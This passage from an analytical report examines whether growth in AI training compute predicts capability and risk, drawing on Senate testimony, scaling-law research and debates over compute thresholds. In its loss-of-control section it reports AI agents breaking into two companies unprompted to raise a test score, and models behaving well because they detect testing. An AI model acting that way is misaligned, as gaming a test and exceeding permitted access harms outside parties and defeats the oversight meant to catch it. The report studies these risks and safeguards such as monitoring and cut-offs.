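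Clark also disclosed in his last footnote that an Anthropic model had written nearly all of his conclusion. That was probably more informative than the 300,000-fold increase for senators who wanted to know what AI could do in 2022.

### Keeping a lead over China

In June 2026, David Feith, a former National Security Council official at the Hudson Institute think tank, centred his Senate testimony on compute but gave no growth rate for it. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, compared how much computing power the United States and China have. He said Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from the Chinese company Huawei, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He also cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States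 in 2026.

Feith briefly links compute to capability, saying that frontier AI "increasingly rewards scale". On that view, a shortage of chips holds China back, and he wants to maintain that shortage through tighter controls on chips, chipmaking machines and remote chip rental. Chhabra (2025) had made a similar case to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, calling compute the most important of three resources and the only one in which China meaningfully lagged.

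In Feith's testimony, the danger depends mainly on who has the technology. An authoritarian government could use AI to track and coerce particular people, or to find and kill individual enemies in war. He says export controls fit well with "light-touch" regulation at home. He and Blumenthal therefore reach very different conclusions about domestic rules, although both think chips are making AI powerful. Feith does treat Anthropic's Mythos model as a warning about hacking, and he expects similar moments in biology. He testified near the end of the two to three years that Amodei had forecast in 2023, and he still placed those moments in the future. That is one witness's opinion, but it suggests that the biological forecast had not obviously come true.

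### More electricity

The cloud company CoreWeave (2025), which rents out AI chips, told the Senate Commerce Committee that the compute for frontier models had grown about 100,000-fold in seven years. It cited Epoch AI for the figure but showed no chart. It asked for more power generation and transmission, and for faster permits. CoreWeave stood to benefit from these, since its data centres were using about 360 megawatts at the end of 2024 and it had contracted for 1.3 gigawatts by the following May. The threat it described was that other countries, particularly China, would overtake the United States, and it did not argue that AI itself might be dangerous.

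CoreWeave, which sells compute, acknowledged that small gains in performance take orders of magnitude more compute. It treated this as a reason to build more data centres, though a sceptic could read it as a sign of diminishing returns. CoreWeave and Feith both think compute will decide the race, but they disagree about export controls. CoreWeave warned that badly designed controls could help foreign competitors to fill the gap, while Feith's main complaint is that the controls are too loose.

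In *Build AI in America* (2025), Anthropic expected the United States to need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity for AI by 2028. It based this on forecasts of worldwide AI demand, two of which were roughly 80 and 117 gigawatts. The United States uses almost half of the world's data-centre power, so its share of those two forecasts would be between about 40 and 58 gigawatts. A 2023 forecast had put worldwide demand in 2028 at only 14 to 19 gigawatts, so these estimates can change quickly.

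Anthropic expected to use a 2-gigawatt data centre for a single training run in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. The 2028 data centre would have more than twice the capacity of all the data centres OpenAI was renting at the end of 2025. Several American companies would want one that size, so frontier training alone would need 20 to 25 gigawatts. Anthropic asked the government to offer federal land for data centres, speed up environmental reviews and help connect new power plants to the grid.

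This doesn't contradict Amodei's testimony, because in 2023 he also wanted America to stay ahead. But a senator would think from the 2023 document alone that the growth of AI called for safety tests, and from the 2025 document's executive summary alone that it called for power lines.

### The same rate, different requests

Converting the stated totals to yearly rates shows how little the witnesses and authors differ about the growth itself.

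| Source | Growth in training compute | Growth factor per year | Form | What follows, in their view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | More than 300,000-fold since the early 2010s | At least 3.5, over ten years | Stated | Public computing and testing |
| Amodei | More chips and faster chips | 2.8 to 10 | Stated | Safety tests and a secure supply chain |
| Harris and colleagues | More than fourfold a year | Over 4 | Chart | AI is a national security problem |
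| CoreWeave | 100,000-fold in seven years | 5.2 | Stated | More power and faster permits |

The same growth figure can support different policies because each request also depends on a further belief, about biological weapons, the independence of research, China's intentions or the state of the power grid. A senator who accepted both CoreWeave's figure and Amodei's account of biological weapons would have good reason to ask for safety tests before approving another power station. A few clear cases are enough to show that this is possible, but they can't show how often people draw each conclusion.

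The figure still affects how urgent nearly all of these arguments are. If training compute doubled only every two years, Amodei would have had less reason to expect a dangerous model so soon, and Anthropic would have needed far fewer power stations. Rapid growth also counts against slow remedies. Amodei told the Senate Judiciary Committee that moving chip production to the United States would probably take five to seven years, while he expected some very dangerous uses of AI within two to three. On that timeline, new factories would come too late to help with the first dangers, but Congress would still have to choose between tests, export controls and faster permits.

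## Does more compute make AI more capable?

Over about a decade, more compute does make AI more capable. Developers have repeatedly built much more capable systems by training similar models with much more compute, and experiments partly explain why this works. But from one year to the next, training compute is a poor guide to how capable the best systems are, and it has become a worse one since late 2024.

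### The formula for prediction error

The firmest evidence for the capability step comes from experiments on predicting text. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To score it, researchers take text the model has not seen, find the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. The result, called the loss, is a measure of prediction error, and lower is better. In its simplest form, the scaling law is

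reducible error ∝ C^(−α),

where C is training compute and α is a small positive number. The reducible error is the part above a floor that no model can get below, since nobody could guess every next word of a novel. To halve it, a developer has to multiply compute by 2^(1/α). If α is 0.05, that means 2²⁰, or about a million times the compute.

The value 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on web pages shared by Reddit users. Prediction error fell smoothly as compute rose by eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the network had little effect on the error, even when the ratio of its width to its depth changed by a factor of 40. Because the researchers varied the scale deliberately, their results show that more compute, with a bigger model and more data to match, causes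 lower prediction error.

However, Kaplan and colleagues fitted their formula to the total error and left out the floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that this can easily make α look less than half its true size. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that fitting the same data gave an α of 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with one. Small differences in α greatly change how much compute it takes to halve the error. The table uses Epoch AI's figure for the growth of training compute, 4.4 times a year, and its last row shows what would happen if α were twice the 2020 value.

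| α | Compute needed to halve the error | Fall in error from one year's growth | Years of growth needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (total error) | 1,000,000 times | 7% | 9.4 |
| 0.065 (reducible error) | 43,000 times | 9% | 7.2 |
| 0.10 (reducible error) | 1,000 times | 14% | 4.7 |

The line on a compute chart would look the same in all three cases.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trends had to level off. They calculated that their equations for compute and for data would contradict each other at around 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 24 times that. By then developers no longer followed the 2020 formula, which would have increased training data about threefold between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If GPT-4 trained on almost 13 trillion tokens, as Our World in Data reports, training data grew more than 40-fold. *From Approximation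 to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats the scaling law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between experiments.

### From prediction error to abilities

The formula predicts a model's average error on text, but not which abilities the model will have or how much compute it will take to get them. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that smooth improvement in the error might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability", much as steady economic growth doesn't show which inventions produced it.

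Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes a common pattern in which a model's performance on some task stays trivial as compute grows, then rises sharply at a point nobody knew in advance. Gradual improvement can produce such a jump when a task has many steps. If a model must get all ten steps of a problem right, it solves 11% of problems when it gets each step right 80% of the time, and 60% when it gets each step right 95% of the time. Scoring only the final answers would make the gradual improvement on individual steps look like a breakthrough.

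Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, accept that abilities would be predictable if researchers could find measures that changed smoothly. They think such measures are hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills. So Amodei could not have gotten the date for his forecast about biological weapons from a scaling law.

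### Test scores and training compute

The record since 2010 fits Our World in Data's view that AI has improved largely through scale. But methods, data and chips also improved over that period, so the record alone can't show how much of AI's improvement came from compute.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) try to separate these causes. They compared the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of capability. After allowing for each model's developer and release date, they found that ten times the compute was associated with 2.2 times the odds of a correct answer. On that estimate, ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%.

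At the frontier, compute accounts for most of the improvement. The top score rose from 30% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85% for GPT-4.5, while training compute rose about 5,000-fold by the researchers' figures. According to their formula, that increase in compute alone would have raised the score slightly more than it actually rose.

The 5,000-fold figure is shaky because it relies on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest run it knows of. If GPT-4.5 used only as much compute as Grok 4, compute would have risen about 630-fold, and the same formula would still attribute nearly 90% of the gain (measured in log-odds) to that increase. Mertens and colleagues reached the same broad conclusion when they dropped every model whose figures came from the source of the GPT-4.5 estimate.

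Across all 809 models, including those away from the frontier, compute explains much less of the variation in scores, only 32%. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold in about two years. Extra compute also seems to improve scores less at larger scales. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute went with 1.6 times the odds of a correct answer, compared with 3 times among the smaller half. Each half contains only 61 models, so these two figures are rough.

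The study leaves out reasoning models, which have since led the field. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, includes them and kept rising rapidly up to September 2026. But without compute figures for the top scorers, nobody outside the companies can say how closely the index followed training compute.

### Poor returns

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, agrees that scaling has worked but objects that it takes a great deal of compute. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that halving the error on Kaplan and colleagues' graph, from 6 to 3, took a million times as much compute. If accuracy is one divided by the error, compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists tend to call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of its size, but those powers are rarely higher than 3.

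Ord cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. He thinks this doesn't solve the problem, because each further improvement still multiplies the compute needed by the same factor as before. He concludes that the scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

How poor the returns look depends on the measure. Prediction error is an average of logarithms, so a model with an error of 6 typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 400, and a model with an error of 3 gives it about 1 in 20. Measured by this probability, a million times the compute produced a 20-fold improvement, compared with a twofold improvement on Ord's measure, the error itself. A 20-fold improvement is still small for that much more compute, but there is no obvious reason to prefer Ord's measure.

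Ord also says that the later Chinchilla study makes matters worse, because its curve of error against compute bends away from a straight line. But the Chinchilla formula includes a minimum error that no amount of compute can remove, and that minimum would bend the curve this way even if the rest of the error kept falling at a steady rate.

Even with poor returns, AI can keep getting more capable as long as developers keep multiplying their compute. Ord explains the success of scaling this way. When the scaling laws appeared, academics would have ruled out an experiment larger than any computer science department had ever run, but a company could raise $100 million for it. Poor returns therefore matter most for the future, since companies can't multiply their spending indefinitely.

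### How long can the trend continue?

In June 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued in AI as Normal Technology that people were reading too much into the trend. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in the 2000s and airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s, largely because manufacturers no longer thought extra speed was worth the cost. The earlier trends gave no sign that they were about to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the size of AI models as a similar business decision, and thought there might be a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none. The largest known training run has since used 1.4 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4, which is within that range.

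They also doubted that developers could find enough new text. YouTube has about 150 billion minutes of video, but much of it is music, still images or game footage. They estimated that transcripts of the rest would come to much less than the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3, and that filtering would remove at least nine-tenths of the transcripts. In their view, developers never quite run out of data, but each new batch costs more. Text written by AI models can fill particular gaps, such as in mathematics or rare languages. They didn't expect it to replace human writing in bulk, because AlphaGo's method of learning by playing against itself suits few activities outside games.

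Some of their evidence has aged. They wrote that language models did poorly on tests of learning unfamiliar tasks. Within a year, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 solved about 80% of one set of puzzles of this kind, as Ord and his interviewer discussed in 2025 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. (The preview had practised on similar puzzles, and the version OpenAI released scored about 50%.)

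Narayanan and Kapoor were also unwilling to extrapolate a slowdown. By late 2024 the press was reporting that several companies had trained larger models and been disappointed. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor said it was premature to conclude that scaling had stopped working, since the companies might have had technical faults that they could fix. This seems right, because a few months of bad news can't show that progress has ended any more than a rising line can show that it will continue.

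### Do small gains in error bring large gains in usefulness?

Under the 2020 formula, using 70 times the compute lowers prediction error by only about a fifth. OpenAI increased compute by roughly that factor from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Users noticed a dramatic improvement both times, and Ord himself told 80,000 Hours that GPT-3 felt "worlds away" from GPT-2. So the returns to compute may be quite good in terms of what people can do with a model, even though they look terrible in terms of error.

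Kaplan and colleagues suggested that when prediction error is already close to its minimum, even a small further fall could represent a large improvement in quality. But prediction error can also fall without any such improvement. Ord imagines training a model on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. The model would keep getting better at predicting its training material, but after a while it would only be learning more nursery rhymes.

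GPT-4.5 provides a rough test, because Ord puts its training compute at about ten times GPT-4's. He considers it a disappointment, noting that OpenAI announced it with little fanfare, said it wasn't a frontier model, and soon made plans to withdraw it. But GPT-4.5 had the highest score of any model Mertens and colleagues studied, although, compared with its developer's other models, it got less out of its compute than Llama 2 70B did. The extra compute probably helped, but by less than earlier jumps would have led people to expect. One model can't settle the question, particularly when outsiders are guessing at its compute.

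Rising revenue alone doesn't show that more compute makes AI more useful. OpenAI has published two graphs showing its compute and revenue both tripling every year. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord doubts that the extra compute caused the extra revenue, because a company that earns more can also afford more chips. He is right that we can't tell from the graphs which explanation is correct. Revenue also depends on much besides a model's abilities. Narayanan and colleagues give the example of a food-delivery app that works only 80% of the time, which few people would want to use however impressive its successes were.

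The reply to Ord therefore has good support from the jumps up to GPT-4, and much weaker support after that.

### Improvements that barely move the dot

Since late 2024, developers have made much of their progress through reinforcement learning and inference compute. Ord compares pre-training to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to giving the employee more time to do the job. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use that time well.

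A chart of training compute mostly misses these gains. If a developer spends 1% as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, then multiplies the reinforcement learning compute by ten, total training compute rises by about 9%. That moves the model's dot up by 0.04 orders of magnitude. Extra inference compute doesn't move the dot at all. The chart can therefore flatten while capability keeps rising. A better model can even appear lower on the chart, as with GPT-5, which very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5. On Epoch AI's index, models without reasoning have improved at less than half the overall rate.

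Ord has estimated how much these newer uses of compute improve performance. He used two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for high-school students. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, but multiplying reinforcement learning compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He concluded that reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute as inference for the same gain. A later chart for o3 fits this conclusion, since the score rose from about 26% to 88% when reinforcement learning compute increased by a factor of 10,000.

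| Improvement | Extra inference compute | Extra reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 80% on AIME | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| A gain like that from one GPT generation to the next, or 100 times the pre-training | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The bottom row is much less certain than the top one because it assumes that 1,000 times the inference compute improves a model as much as 100 times the pre-training compute. The result from the board game Hex that Aschenbrenner used would lower the 1,000 to about 250, and the reinforcement-learning figure from a million to about 63,000. Even the top row comes mainly from one mathematics contest and from charts whose compute axes have no numbers.

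Scaling up reinforcement learning at first brought gains for little extra compute, because developers were doing so little of it. Once it uses as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold multiplies total training compute by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025, and Ord concluded that the gains available for little extra compute were nearly over.

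Inference has a different drawback. Somebody has to pay for it every time they use the model. In the puzzle test, the o3 preview made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and wrote about as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica. Ord told 80,000 Hours that his ten-year-old could solve the same puzzle in a couple of minutes.

Some of Ord's readers replied that reinforcement learning for language models is still new, so developers may find much more efficient ways to do it. Ord accepts that new kinds of scaling could take over as old ones run out, but sees no guarantee that they will arrive in time. *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, a LessWrong post, raises the possibility of thresholds, where a $100,000 query could solve a research problem that a $100 query could not, and so might be well worth the money. This is a good reply for a few very valuable problems, but not for everyday uses,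 where customers would balk at the price.

The gains are also uneven. Narayanan and colleagues found in December 2024 that o1 had improved greatly on mathematics and physics exams, slightly on biology and hardly at all on English. Extra thinking helps most when a problem has a clear right answer, and it can't supply knowledge that the model never learned. Similarly, Ord says reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer. He thinks benchmark scores have therefore become less representative of what models can do on other tasks.

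In February 2026, Ord wrote in his thread with Tremlett that he expected only a little slowing that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+", so the steady rise of Epoch AI's index in 2026 doesn't refute him. He thought scaling of all kinds would come to matter about half as much to AI progress as it had since 2020.

### Ten years of growth against one

Mertens and colleagues estimate that, among models from the same major developer and after allowing for release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. That gap, 1.6 orders of magnitude, equals two and a half years of growth in training compute at Epoch AI's rate. Ten years of growth at that rate comes to 6.4 orders of magnitude, four times the gap.

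Over the long run, then, capability rises reliably with training compute. If developers increase training compute a millionfold over the next decade and find enough useful data, their models will very likely be much more capable by then. Nobody can say which abilities those models would have, and the experiments don't guarantee that the gains will continue at scales no one has tried.

Training compute is a weak predictor of how much AI will improve in a given year. A year's growth in compute is well within the ordinary variation between models from the same company, and reinforcement learning and inference can now add a good deal of capability without raising the line on the chart. AI can therefore keep improving in a year when the line is flat, and a steep rise doesn't show that the best systems have improved unusually fast.

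## Why would more capable AI be more dangerous, and do the charts say so?

People who think more capable AI would be more dangerous usually give one of three reasons. AI could help more people do serious harm (misuse), AI systems could pursue aims their developers did not intend and become harder to stop (loss of control), or capability could grow faster than institutions and safeguards adapt (pace). Charts of training compute give some support to a premise all three share, that much more capable systems will probably arrive soon. The arguments also depend on premises about attackers, training methods and governments, and people who agree about the growth of compute still disagree about those.

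| Version | What else has to be true | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Some people want to do serious harm but lack the skill. AI supplies it, safeguards don't stop them, and defenders don't gain as much as attackers. | Trials comparing people with and without AI, and records of how criminals use it |
| Loss of control | Training produces behaviour nobody intended. Tests miss it, the system has enough access to do great damage, and people can't stop it in time. | How AI agents behave in realistic conditions, and what access companies give them |
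| Pace | New abilities reach the world quickly. Laws and safeguards take longer, and the harm done in the meantime is hard to undo. | Rates of adoption, and how long laws and repairs take |

### Misuse

Anthropic's biology study, which Amodei described to the Senate in 2023, addressed only whether AI supplies the missing skill. Much less is known about the attackers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use AI. The best-known database of AI incidents relies on news reports, so it includes only incidents that journalists discovered and chose to cover.

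The best recent evidence for the risk of misuse comes from computer security. In 2026 Dawn Song's group reported that AI agents could find and exploit flaws in real software, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into at least two companies. Someone who could direct such agents would need much less skill than a hacker does now. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of most catastrophic scenarios, but in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) they accept that AI might help attackers more than defenders, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They also think open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are at most a few months behind the leading closed ones. If so, the safeguards on a company's own product delay attackers even less than the 2023 survey by Harris and colleagues suggested.

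Those safeguards also have a weakness that better training may not fix. An attacker who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password might ask a model to summarise some social media profiles and then to write a persuasive email. Each request is harmless by itself, and nothing in it shows whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences have to be outside the model, in email filters, browsers and operating systems.

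Narayanan and Kapoor argue against the misuse argument that capability helps defenders too. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have been better than any unaided person at finding software flaws. These tools came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same pattern if governments pay for schools and hospitals to use it. In biology, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical know-how that is hard to learn from text. Governments can make all of these harder to get, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

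Earlier tools are an encouraging but imperfect precedent, partly because they took some expertise to use and AI agents may not. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that the earlier transition was rough, with a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. That is tolerable for websites, but an equally rough transition in biology could kill a great many people. The danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given ability, and on how quickly the other side catches up. This could differ between hacking and biology even if one model provided both abilities, but the chart would still show that model as a single dot.

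### Loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor say the fear of losing control rests on two claims. The first is that AI systems gain power (the ability to change their surroundings) as they become more capable, and the second is that powerful systems escape human control. They accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They would accept the whole growth curve and still deny that disaster is likely, so the curve can't settle this dispute.

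People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making the system act as its developers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the system's power. Companies can do this with ordinary methods from engineering and computer security, such as giving each system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, making its actions reversible and installing automatic cut-offs.

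Narayanan and Kapoor also think companies have good reasons to use them. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, its owner would switch it off long before trusting it with anything important. Their best evidence is from self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader in safety, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, with the laxest safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. But these are only a few companies, in an industry where everyone can see a crash and tell whose car caused it. They point out that social media has worked out differently, because researchers still can't agree on how much harm the recommendation algorithms do.

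Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that agents trained to maximise a single score would, in open-ended situations, be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous". The strongest recent evidence against this came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into two companies, unprompted, to raise a test score.

The incident doesn't refute the broader argument, since the bad behaviour came to light early and did little damage. But that argument depends on early trials being safe. A robot that steals paperclips in a trial costs its owner a few dollars, while a more capable system could do serious harm before anyone had decided to trust it. This is a good reason to think that capability brings danger, and it is based on the agents' behaviour and the weakness of the test environment, not on how much compute went into training them.

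A system might also behave well in tests because it can tell that it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they call it an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. The AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, disagrees. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself, and that the resulting models will be capable enough to make today's estimates of AI's limits irrelevant. If that is right, experience with self-driving cars is little guide to what comes next. The line on a compute chart could look the same before either a self-improvement loop or decades of gradual change.

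By calling catastrophic misalignment "speculative", Narayanan and Kapoor mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and that researchers could find out. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. The equivalent for AI would be studies of what training does to a system's aims and whether monitors catch bad behaviour, while another decade of data on training compute wouldn't help much.

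### Pace

A growth chart bears most directly on the argument about pace, which compares how fast AI advances with how fast institutions respond. The chart shows at most the first of these speeds. The argument also requires a measure of the second, and some reason to think that institutions can't repair the damage afterwards.

The European Union's AI Act gives a rough measure of how fast institutions act. The EU agreed on the Act in December 2023, but according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, its requirements for the most powerful general-purpose models applied only from August 2025. Over those 20 months, training compute growing fivefold a year would increase about 15-fold. Developers also introduced reasoning models in that time. The United States has been slower in some respects. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in 2026 that even measures supported by both sides of the debate, such as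 transparency rules and audits, had not yet led to concrete federal action.

People and firms adopt AI much more slowly than developers improve it. *AI as Normal Technology* cites an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Hospitals have reason to be careful, because a widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. If most harm comes from how people use AI, slow adoption gives institutions time even while the line on a compute chart rises steeply.

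The economic record so far fits that view. The journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are too relaxed about AI's dangers, agreed with them in May 2026 that AI was affecting work slowly. Economic growth was about average and American unemployment was below 5%.

Slow adoption does not protect anyone from attackers, however, because a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, even if a hospital may need years to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor make this distinction themselves, and their argument about misuse relies entirely on defence. The pace argument is therefore much stronger for hacking than for unemployment. Even for hacking, the danger depends on whether attackers gain abilities faster than hospitals and software companies fix their systems, and a compute chart does not measure either speed.

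### When the law treats compute as a sign of risk

Although compute can't settle these disputes, several governments have used it to decide which models deserve attention. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to notify the government, report how they protected the models from theft, and share the results of tests in which experts tried to make the models misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since passed laws with the same threshold.

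The EU AI Act set its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP, and attached more duties to it. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about twice as much training compute as the European threshold, and Grok 4 about five times as much as the American one. The GPT-4 estimate is too uncertain for us to be confident that the model is above or below either threshold. This matters less for a law than for a chart, because developers know how much compute they used and the law can require them to report it.

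People usually justify compute thresholds by arguing that more capable AI is more dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons as possible misuses, and adds that more capable models will probably have dangerous abilities nobody has seen yet. Because such abilities are hard to anticipate, regulators want a measure they can apply before they know what a model can do.

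### The case for a crude filter

Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that training compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. Because all three correlations are imperfect, they call compute a "very crude proxy" rather than a measure of danger. If, for illustration, each correlation were 0.8 and the errors at each stage were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.5, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

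They argue that a crude measure is good enough for a first filter. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, but can't test its capabilities until the model exists. The cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. Developers can't easily evade a threshold by using less compute, because that usually produces a worse model. Training costs also rise with compute, so small firms and universities mostly stay below the threshold. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10²⁶ run at about $70 million, on rather optimistic assumptions about chip rental prices.

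The consequences of crossing a compute threshold are therefore what matter. Heim and Koessler want it to trigger notification and testing, with the test results determining what else the developer must do. European law already treats online platforms this way. A platform with 45 million monthly users has to assess the risks it creates, although reaching that number does not in itself make it dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats thresholds for compute, capability and risk as serving different purposes.

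If a compute threshold is used as a filter to decide which models to test, harmless models will sometimes cross it, but this only leads to some unnecessary testing. Dangerous models that stay below the threshold are a more serious problem because the filter misses them altogether, so the case for using it depends on there being few of them.

### What the filter might miss

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relation between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" because better data and training methods keep making small models more capable. One of her examples is Aya 23 8B, which easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters.

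Such examples are weaker evidence than they look, because training compute depends on data as well as parameters. Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. The usual formula puts its training compute at 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice GPT-3's. A threshold based on compute, unlike one based on parameters, would have ranked the two models correctly. Still, Mertens and colleagues found that compute explains only about a third of the variation in test scores, which supports Hooker's broader point.

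Hooker also objects that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. She accepts that scale makes some problems worse, such as larger models' tendency to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but those effects appear in models far below either threshold. The thresholds are precautions against future dangers, and when she wrote, no model in use met the American one. She asks governments to say which dangers they have in mind, because otherwise nobody can judge whether the thresholds are set at the right level.

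Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker neglects what a threshold is for and what the existing laws require. They are right that most of her criticisms apply more to using compute as a final verdict than to using it as a first filter. But her demand for a justification still applies to a filter. "Systemic risk" covers hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and there is no reason why all three should become serious at the same amount of compute. Two states also kept the number from a revoked order, which is consistent with Hooker's earlier warning that policy is hard to change once introduced.

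Changes in how developers build models have since strengthened her case. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, defended thresholds on the grounds that the leading language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute. GPT-5 very likely broke that pattern. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that a model below the threshold can match one above it if someone runs it with enough inference compute, though a model as capable as GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its normal amount. But a law that counted inference compute would have to regulate how people use each model, which is much harder than checking one number before release.

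It has also become less clear which training compute to count. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, partly because later training typically added about 1%, and at most about 14%, in the general-purpose models they knew of. But xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested that reinforcement learning had used as much compute as pre-training. Under Heim and Koessler's rule, a developer could now do half of a model's training in a stage that isn't counted. An introductory passage of the EU AI Act avoids this by including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data in the total.

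### How a fixed number ages

A compute threshold that covers a handful of models when a law passes may cover hundreds a few years later. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP, starting with Grok 3 in February 2025.

| Start of year | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, median | Conservative to aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|
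| 2026 | 10 | |
| 2027 | about 30 | about 10 to 80 |
| 2028 | 80 | |
| 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

The top of the range for 2030 is unlikely because training alone would require around 700 gigawatts of power, when most forecasts for all AI data centres that year were around 100. But even the conservative scenario, in which spending on the largest training runs soon levels off, puts 61 models above the threshold. Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁷, would limit the number of models above it only briefly, since the median projection puts more than 100 models above that level by 2030.

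*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* uses a different method and is somewhat more cautious. Its median forecast for the number of models above 10²⁶ reaches 81 at the end of 2028, about a year later than Epoch AI's. For the European threshold of 10²⁵, it forecasts 165 models by then, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306, compared with about 30 in April 2025. These totals differ from the number of models that regulators would have to supervise, because some developers will never offer their models in Europe or the United States, and some companies that modify existing models may have duties of their own. Outsiders can't easily check the projections because so few leading models now have compute estimates.

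The growing number of models that cross the threshold is a reason to raise it, especially as the cost of crossing it falls. Heim and Koessler cite a trend in which the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, their $70 million training run would cost about $19 million four years later, and many more companies could afford it.

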